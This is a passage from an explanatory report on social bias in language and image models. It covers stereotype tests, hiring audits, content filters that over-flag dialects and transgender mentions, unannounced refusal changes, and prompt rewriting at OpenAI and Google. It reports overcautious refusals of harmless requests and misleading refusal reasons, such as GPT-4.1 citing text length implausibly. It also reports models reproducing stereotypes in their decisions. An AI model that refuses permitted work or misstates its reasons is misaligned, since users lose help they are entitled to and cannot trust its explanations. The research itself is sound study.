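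Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested produced a significant association, and the strongest were about race. The test doesn't allow "neither" as an answer, which probably makes the scores higher than they would be with free answers. But a model with no association would still average about 0, because its choices would cancel out.

The team then tested the models' decisions by having each model write short profiles of two people and assign them to two roles. In one case, a married couple, Julia and Ben, were to lead workshops on weddings and on management, and GPT-4 tended to assign Ben the management workshop. In another, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary job and the White candidate for an executive job. On average, the models chose the stereotyped assignment significantly more than half the time.

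When the researchers had GPT-4 moderate its own responses, it largely failed to detect the bias. Refusals didn't solve the problem either, because the models declined only about 20% of the decision tasks, mostly those about guilt and weapons, and none of the word tasks.

#### The effect of reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) reran the word test on newer models with and without this reasoning, 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes. They chose stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, so the averages below are probably higher than a broader set would give.

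| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by about two-thirds for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and hardly at all for the other two. OpenAI's figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Reasoning didn't produce a similar reduction for non-social associations, such as the negative association that "cause" gets from phrases like "cause damage". Apsel and Jones conclude that the effect is specific to social stereotypes. The reasoning steps may let a model recognise a stereotype that its developer trained it to avoid, which would help only with stereotypes that are easy to recognise. The largest reduction was for race and guilt, a well-known stereotype, and the smallest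 was for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many harmless uses.

### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

Word-list tests are artificial because people rarely ask a chatbot to label adjectives. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI testing company Giskard, looked for associations in ordinary fiction instead. It covered 23 models from ten providers, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in ten languages, among them English and Hindi.

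Each prompt asked for a short story and specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and a scene, such as going to a job interview. With 79 possible facts and 36 scenes, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages. Three language models then read every story and recorded what it revealed about 19 of the character's attributes, including gender, education and profession.

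To find associations, the researchers measured how much more often a trait appeared when the prompt had fixed a particular fact:

lift = P(trait | fact) / P(trait).

If 3% of all characters worked in finance and 9% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. Many of these are harmless, such as the link between being old and being retired. They had 247 people in the UK rate whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

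All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones each. All of them gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries unusually often, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models tended to produce somewhat fewer harmful associations than those from Google and Alibaba, but the difference wasn't statistically conclusive.

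These counts measure how many stereotypes a model reproduces, not how often readers will see them. A trait that rises from 1% of stories to 2% has a lift of 2, the same as one that rises from 40% to 80%. Some of the harmful pairs also match real workforces. Administrative support jobs were linked to women in all ten languages, and women do hold most of those jobs in many countries. Whether the link counts as bias therefore depends on what the outputs are meant to match.

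The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. Roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, the models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated, while they linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages tied to developing countries. With some exceptions, a model produced more harmful associations about a minority when the prompt was in a language whose speakers include that minority. A developer who tests only in English would miss many of these associations. The study probably missed some too, because nearly 90% of its raters were White and all lived in the UK.

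Le Jeune and colleagues also had the 23 models rate the same pairs for harm. The models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, with a correlation of 0.62. Every model wrote stories containing stereotypes that it flagged as harmful when asked (Le Jeune and Rivera Campos, 2026, *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*). But the models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and those about income, education, age and religion as less harmful. A developer who used a language model to screen for stereotypes would therefore be relying on its weakest judgements for education and income, which were among the attributes with the most harmful associations.

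### Do associations predict decisions?

A model that writes "Ben" after "office" might still judge Julia's job application fairly. Psychologists have likewise argued for years about how well the Implicit Association Test predicts people's behaviour, and studies have had mixed results.

Bai and colleagues tested the link between word associations and decisions in GPT-4. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high, which would turn an even chance into 73%. The test's design weakens this evidence, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt and its word choices could have influenced the decision that followed. The researchers also designed the decisions to mirror the word lists, which they acknowledge may limit how far the result applies to real situations.

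In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe that case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and audit 14 models, measuring their hiring decisions directly. They built pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and asked each model whether to call the applicant for a phone screening. Each model judged 24,024 of these pairs, applying to 6,006 real job adverts. Other pairs compared men with women.

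GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, behaved much like the screener in the invented example. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the pairs. In the other 1,396, it chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. A field experiment with human recruiters at large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the newer models significantly favoured White applicants or men.

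| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

(The race gap for Gemini and the gender gap for Gemma are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models.)

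These results support the objection. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both scored around 0.5 on the word test without reasoning, yet neither favoured White applicants or men in the hiring decisions. Llama's only clear gap favoured women. Anyone predicting these decisions from the association scores would have got the direction of a gap wrong or expected one that wasn't there.

But the audit tested only yes-or-no decisions about one applicant at a time, and Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less biased in this format than when it compared two people. The audit also used names as the cue, which is the best-known test for discrimination and so the one developers are most likely to have trained against. In the study of German dialects, the bias that each model showed in the association task also appeared in its decisions.

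The gaps in favour of Black and female applicants are also covert bias if the target is equal treatment. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' further training overcorrected at first and has since moved some models towards neutrality, though they can't confirm the cause from their audit. More realistic tests may also produce larger gaps. When Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context to the prompts, they found interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates.

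The direction of the bias can also depend on which decision a researcher measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. The difference was $899 for GPT-4o-mini.

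Some of that gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one model in the role of a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. An employer who audited only interview choices could find no bias against women and still offer them less money.

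## How filters treat groups unequally

An output filter learns what to block from examples that people wrote and labelled, so it can pick up their biases. The usual result is over-flagging, in which the filter marks harmless content as harmful more often for some groups than for others. The filter then adds its own bias to the model's.

### The effect on each group's share

A small gap in blocking rates barely changes who appears in the outputs. The filter for sexual images that Hao and colleagues simulated would have blocked 4.8% of the pictures of women and 3.1% of the pictures of men. If a generator produced 100 pictures of female CEOs and 900 of male CEOs, about 95 of the women and 872 of the men would pass a filter with those rates, and the female share would fall from 10% to 9.8%. To halve the share to 5%, the filter would have to block 54% of the pictures of women while still blocking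 only 3.1% of the pictures of men.

The generator therefore causes nearly all of the imbalance in this example. The gap matters more to people who want pictures of women, because the filter would block a larger share of what they ask for.

The gap also doesn't prove that the filter is biased, because the generator may have drawn women more suggestively. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) left the same question open about Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which flagged 36 of 4,614 images and was more likely to flag those whose captions mentioned women. To tell whether a filter is biased, a tester has to give it content that differs only in the group depicted.

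### Why filters over-flag some groups

The crudest filters remove any text that contains a word on a list, whatever the context. The developers of C4, the web text collection, used a list of sexual terms this way. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research found such lists also remove sex education and non-pornographic writing by queer people.

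Learned classifiers can behave similarly. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) analysed queer artists' prompts to DALL·E 3 and which ones the system rejected. Prompts containing "body", "fingers" or "tongues" were more likely to fail. This is only a correlation, but it fits the artists' impression that the system was strict about bodies.

Classifiers trained on abusive examples can also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse, which OpenAI tried to fix with its template sentences. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier trained on labelled internet comments. A sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68 for toxicity when it called him Christian and 0.90 when it called him Muslim. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second version. Pornography in the training data can have the same effect on words for women or transgender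 people if the classifier mostly sees those words beside sexual vocabulary.

#### Dialect

Some of the bias comes from annotators who misread a dialect they don't speak. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2019 study found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American Language. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them each tweet's likely dialect. A later study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

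Developers increasingly use language models to label data, but this doesn't eliminate bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models as annotators, and 18 of them rated texts in African American Language as more toxic on average, though the difference was small.

Ghimire ran the filter toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American Language and 10,000 in Standard American English. The African American Language tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and the filter flagged more of them at practically every threshold. But he assumed that all the tweets were harmless, and the two sets came from different people writing about different things.

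*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used paired prompts to control for subject matter. GPT-5.4 rewrote 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image requests from Standard American English into five other dialects. The researchers then ran all the versions through two open research filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's guardrail model. The table shows two of the dialects.

| Filter | Prompts | Standard American | African American | Chicano |
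|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless, flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| NSFW-T | Harmful, caught | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% |
| LatentGuard | Harmless, flagged | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| LatentGuard | Harmful, caught | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% |
| OpenAI | Harmless, flagged | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Harmful, caught | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% |

Filters both flag harmless prompts and miss harmful ones. NSFW-T flags more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American Language as in Standard American English, while OpenAI's model hardly ever flags a harmless prompt but misses somewhat more of the harmful ones. Filters do not penalise every dialect. NSFW-T treats Indian English much like the standard version and flags fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English.

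Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the gaps. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until their measured difference in meaning from the originals was about as large as that of the dialect versions. In one case, NSFW-T gave a prompt about a boy on a skateboard a score of 0.05, the version with typos 0.04, and the version in African American Language 0.92. The study's main weakness is that a language model wrote the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them, so the filters may have responded partly to exaggerated imitations of each dialect.

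#### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups use the slurs aimed at them as terms of pride or friendship, so a slur's meaning depends on who is speaking, which a filter usually can't detect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2021 study in which a popular toxicity scorer rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine newer systems on 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the community the slur targets had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. WildGuard, a guardrail model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts, which may partly explain this. But none of the nine systems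 matched the communities' judgments well, and almost all of them did no better than chance on the slur against Black people, where the match was worst.

### Seven filters on the same web sentences

Stranisci and colleagues compared four pretraining filters, which remove text from the training data before a model learns from it, with three guardrail models. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, picked out sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin, and recorded which systems flagged each sentence. Some of the mentions were group names, such as "transgender", and others were names of people whose gender or country of birth the researchers looked up in Wikidata, a public database.

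| System | What it is | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock | List of sexual terms, used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Classifier trained on banned Reddit forums | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail model from Meta | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail model from academic researchers | 33.0% | 48.1% |
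| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail model from Alibaba | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The sexual word list and all three guardrail models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. All four also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of mentions of women and 19.4% of mentions of men. The guardrail models come from three developers and follow different lists of harms, so one company's policy can't explain the pattern.

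Gaps this large can change a group's share much more than the 4.8% and 3.1% rates do. If 10% of the sentences in a collection mentioned transgender people and the rest mentioned cisgender people, then at these rates the sexual word list would cut the transgender share to 4.8%, and Llama Guard would cut it to 8.1%.

But the sentences are not typical of the web, where far fewer than half of all mentions of cisgender people contain a sexual term. Stranisci and colleagues write that they computed the rates on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. This can't be exactly right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would then add up to at least 100%, and they add up to only 77%. Selecting sentences this way could exaggerate the gap. If slur lists rarely catch sentences about transgender people, more of the flagged sentences about them must come from the sexual word list,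 which is also the filter whose results match the guardrail models' most closely.

The gap may also reflect real differences in content. If the web's sentences about transgender people come from pornography more often than those about other groups, a filter for sexual content would correctly flag more of them. The filtered collection would still contain fewer mentions of transgender people, but the remedy would be to find better text about them rather than to repair the filter.

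Central America has the most extreme figures. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region or its people, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences, but the percentages imply at least about 445, so chance alone wouldn't explain the result. A few pornographic sites repeating the same phrases might explain it, but the paper doesn't report how many sites or documents the sentences came from. Its margins of error are also calculated as if every sentence were independent. Other regions have much smaller samples, and the Eastern European rates fit a sample of only 63. The Central American result is weak evidence of how filters treat Central Americans in general, though it is good evidence of how they treat these sentences.

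#### What people would have kept

Two linguistics students interning on the project read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they decided whether to remove the document from the training data, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the pretraining filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that the guardrail models flagged.

Some of these flags are plainly mistakes. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence on how doctors examine warts, which the annotators would have kept as health information. Whether others are mistakes depends on one's values. The annotators would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it would make sex workers less visible, but would have removed an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified them. All three guardrail models marked both advertisements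 as unsafe, as many companies' policies would.

These percentages don't mean that nine in ten flags are wrong, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, where mistakes are most likely. The two students also can't represent the range of people the filters affect, and they disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences. They were deciding what a model should learn from, which calls for more tolerance than deciding what a chatbot should write to a user. The study tested the guardrail models on isolated web sentences, so it doesn't show how often they would flag a chatbot's own answers about transgender people.

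### Refusals that change without notice

A company can change its filters at any time, so an audit may soon be out of date. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the same test every week or two during the summer of 2025. They took 401 social issues from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page. DeepSeek also received the pages in Chinese. OpenAI's guardrail model checked the pages directly.

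Encyclopedia articles should rarely break a content policy, and the models refused few of them, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But the refusals were uneven, with DeepSeek refusing 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China and GPT-5 refusing 0.4%. Of the pages that OpenAI's guardrail model flagged, 81.5% were flagged for violence, including one that described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

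The largest changes came at the end of the summer:

- Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the guardrail model showed no such increase.
- In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, because it began refusing "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later.

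OpenAI had announced neither change. Texas lawmakers passed a bill on abortion pills that same week, but Dai and colleagues stress they can only speculate about a connection.

Each topic had only about ten pages, so a few refusals could change its refusal rate substantially. The researchers therefore ran some of the abortion pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular test, so a single run can miss a page that the model usually refuses. The repeated runs show that abortion pages were at high risk of refusal in September, but the size of the increase is uncertain without similar runs from August.

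The overall refusal rates also need careful interpretation. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, often unconvincingly. It refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs partly on grounds of length, but it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. A model that refuses to recite an article may also still discuss its subject, and GPT-5 often offered a summary instead. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the findings are still useful for deciding how to audit models, but they don't show what current models refuse.

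Image generators also refuse prompts about some countries and ethnic groups more often than others. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about mainland China and 52% of those about Ukraine, each written in the local language, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 refused none. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44% of prompts about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of all prompts. Many of the race prompts came from a collection built around stereotypes, so some caution was reasonable. But Nano Banana 2 also refused neutral prompts, such as one about Persian people's social and cultural outlook.

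### Weighing the two errors

A stricter filter removes more harmless content about a group, while a looser one misses more abuse. The same people often suffer from both errors. Black users lose harmless posts when a filter misreads their dialect, and they are frequent targets of the abuse that a looser filter would miss. Over-flagging a group doesn't guarantee it better protection. Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people because its list contains no slurs against transgender people, so it would miss those slurs.

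Tolerating more false alarms is easiest to justify for output filters. A threat or slur from a chatbot does immediate harm, whereas a user whose answer is wrongly blocked usually only has to try again. This reasoning doesn't hold when the second attempt is blocked too, as it would be for someone asking an image generator for an ordinary picture of Persian people.

With pretraining filters, removing too much text tends to do more harm than removing too little. One abusive page among billions changes a model very little, but a filter that removes most of the text about a small group leaves the model with little information about that group, and users get no notice that anything is missing. Developers still have reason to filter, because a model can learn to repeat abuse that is common in its training data.

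### Testing and tuning by group

A developer can find these errors by testing the filter separately on each group:

1. Collect harmless and harmful examples that mention the group or use its dialect, and have members of the group label them.
2. At the current threshold, measure the share of harmless examples that the filter flags and the share of harmful ones that it catches.
3. Compare both rates between groups, and decide which gaps to reduce.
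4. Change the thresholds or retrain the filter, then repeat the test on new examples.

The third step is hard because closing one gap can open another. Suppose a filter has these invented error rates for posts in two dialects:

| Dialect and threshold | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 0.5 | 2% | 90% |
| African American Language, 0.5 | 6% | 94% |
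| African American Language, 0.7 | 2% | 85% |

Raising the threshold for African American Language to 0.7 makes the false-alarm rates equal, but the filter then catches less of the abuse in that dialect than in the standard one. Out of 10,000 posts in African American Language, of which 100 are abusive, the change stops the filter from flagging 396 harmless posts but lets through 9 more abusive ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious those 9 posts are.

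Like a filter that balances outputs by group, this one needs a group label for every post, and a post with the wrong dialect label would be held to the wrong threshold. People could also evade the filter by rewriting abuse in the dialect with the looser threshold. A simpler option is to use one threshold for all dialects and raise it until the false-alarm rate is acceptable for the worst-affected group, but the filter would then miss more abuse in every dialect.

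Testing costs more than tuning. To measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless examples per group. If five people judge each one, as in the study of reclaimed slurs, the harmless examples alone require 15,000 judgements per group. Developers also have to repeat the work as filters change. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test weekly for a year on DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and that repeating each query enough to measure random variation could multiply that cost by a hundred.

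Some guardrail models read their policy as part of the prompt, so a developer can change the wording instead of the threshold. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. The model wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed posts but became more likely to miss real abuse. The new line may have helped the model tell the two apart a little, since scores for reclaimed posts fell further, but Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to the model becoming more lenient overall. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use worsened the judgements of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model.

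Developers can retrain the filter on more varied examples, which doesn't require identifying anyone's group when the filter is used. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on Standard American English, its false-alarm rates for the other dialects differed from its rate for Standard American English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Replacing 1% of the training prompts (about 40) with dialect versions cut this gap to 0.1 points. Replacing half as many left an average gap of about 5 points, and results varied widely between training runs.

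A real filter would probably need far more than 40 examples. The prompts in this test were easy to tell apart because the harmless ones all came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark. The same language model also wrote the dialect versions for both training and testing, so requests written by native speakers would be a harder test.

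## Rewriting prompts to diversify outputs

In prompt rewriting, a developer has the system change the user's request before the model generates anything. Most of the evidence about it comes from image generators, which often already rewrite prompts to fill in details that short requests leave out. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) describes asking DALL·E 3 to "generate a banana", which the system first expanded into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. A developer can use the same step to decide who appears in pictures of people.

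### How the method works

A system that rewrites prompts to diversify its outputs goes through these steps:

1. A language model or a set of rules checks whether the prompt asks for a person and leaves traits such as gender or ethnicity open. "A CEO" does. "A female CEO" leaves only ethnicity open, and "the Founding Fathers" leaves nothing open.
2. The system picks the missing traits at random from a distribution that the developer has chosen as the target.
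3. It adds those traits to the prompt, so that "a CEO" might become "a South Asian woman who is a CEO".
4. The generator draws the new prompt. If the check in step 1 found nothing to fill in, it draws the original request.

Suppose a generator draws a woman for 10% of requests for "a CEO". If step 1 catches a share c of those requests, the system asks for a woman in a share t of the ones it catches, and the generator always complies, then

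share of women = c × t + (1 − c) × 0.1.

If an image generator shows women in 10% of its pictures when the prompt doesn't specify gender, a rewriter can change this by specifying a woman in half of the prompts it catches and a man in the other half. Women will then appear in 50% of the pictures if the rewriter catches every such prompt, and in 42% if it catches 80% of them. Rewriting takes one generation per delivered picture, whereas filtering the same generator's outputs to get a balanced set would take an average of five.

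Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a prompt-rewriting system that lets the user choose the target shares. GPT-4o looks up each group's share of an occupation and returns it with sources and a confidence score. If it finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a dermatological scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The system then divides the batch of prompts in proportion, so a group with a 20% target gets 10 prompts out of 50.

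The researchers tested this on headshots for 30 occupations, using a version of Stable Diffusion and asking for equal numbers from each ethnic group. In high-status jobs, the share of type II skin fell from 69% to 27%, and the share of types V and VI rose from under 2% to 30%. Ethnicity and skin tone don't correspond exactly, so these figures show a large shift but don't measure how closely the system matched the requested ethnic balance.

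A generator may respond more strongly to some added words than to others. Nizam and Davis also ran EntiGen, an older method that adds fixed phrases to the prompt, on the same occupations. Types V and VI then made up 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs, against a target of a third. By the researchers' measure, the results were further from equal shares than with no correction. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, so asking for dark skin has a much stronger effect than asking for light skin. They didn't test this explanation, but the result is a good reason to count traits in the finished pictures as well as in the rewritten prompts.

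Rewriting prompts in vague terms can also fail to diversify images. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested two open image generators that use a language model to interpret prompts. They scored bias by how far the images were from showing equal shares of every group. Rewriting users' prompts, for example from "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", barely changed the scores.

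| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| A new instruction for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

In the method in the bottom row, the language model lists the stereotypes a particular prompt might trigger, then writes standing instructions to avoid them. This method worked best, but the outputs of both generators were still far from equal shares.

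### Hidden words in DALL·E 2

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

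OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but users worked it out by entering unfinished sentences as prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that Andy Baio entered "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement, and DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". In a similar test, described in a news report in the AI Incident Database, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". Most likely, OpenAI's system had added those words to the end of the prompt, and the generator treated them as the text of the sign.

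Offert and Phan object that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". The model's weights did stay the same, and users didn't know that words had been added to their prompts. But someone who asked for a firefighter and had no preference about gender or race lost little. Hiding the added words matters more when they conflict with what the user wanted, because the user can't see what to correct.

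### Rewriting in DALL·E 3

By 2023, ChatGPT was rewriting each user's request as a detailed prompt for DALL·E 3. In the early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more varied people when the user hadn't specified such traits. OpenAI also tried passing the rewritten prompts through a second language model, and scored each set-up on how well its prompts followed the company's guidelines.

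| ChatGPT's instructions | No second model | GPT-4 as second model | Specially trained GPT-3.5 as second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version gained 3.2 points, compared with the 16.3 that the best set-up would have gained. The scores measure only the prompts, and the company warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other.

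OpenAI admits that early versions also over-corrected. They rewrote one prompt about tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes to include "a middle-aged Filipino man" and "a young white woman with freckles" among the potato citizens. In another test, OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park. This changed the man's ethnicity, but also the blurred park behind him.

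The launched system still failed to diversify the pictures for many prompts. When Baum and Villasenor tested it in March and April 2024, a request for "a group of rich people" produced a rewritten prompt that began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a range of skin tones. When they asked only for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. For "a successful person", none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned gender, ethnicity or age, and all 20 pictures showed someone who looked like a young white man.

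OpenAI had said it chose to diversify groups whose make-up the prompt didn't specify, which may be why "a group of" made a difference. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that two newer systems, GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4, still showed more varied people in group pictures than in pictures of one person. The study examined only the finished images, so the cause could be prompt rewriting, training or both.

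### Google's Gemini failure

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over apparent refusals to show white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) covered the pause on 22 February.

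Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. He reasoned that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

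The tuning should have exempted prompts that specify a type of person, such as a Black teacher or a white vet, and prompts that place people in a particular cultural or historical context. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The refusals had a separate cause. Over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and it treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

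According to the account, Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean rewriting prompts, training the model further, or both, so Gemini may not be an example of failed rewriting. But a rewriting system would make the same mistake if it added varied traits to every prompt about people without checking whether the prompt left those traits open. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator drew similar criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

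Google restored the generation of images of people later in 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers using English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists technical improvements, better evaluation sets, more adversarial testing and clear product principles. It doesn't explain how the system now decides which prompts to leave unchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether Google fixed the exemptions, reduced the push for variety, or both.

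### Leaving historical prompts alone

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a general instruction to be diverse distorts depictions of history. They used Wikipedia to establish the racial or gender make-up of 756 groups of people in historical events, then asked DALL·E 3 to draw them with and without the instruction. For race, a classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the researchers scored whether each picture correctly included or omitted each one.

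| Prompt | Correct on which racial groups were present or absent |
|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% |
| With "from diverse racial groups" added | 56.6% |
| With the same phrase and facts from Wikipedia added | 68.6% |

The instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, but accuracy was also low with the original prompts. That may be partly because DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts automatically. Accuracy was highest when a language model read retrieved passages about who had taken part in the event and added that information to the prompt. A developer could do this for every historical request, but each would require a search and an extra model call.

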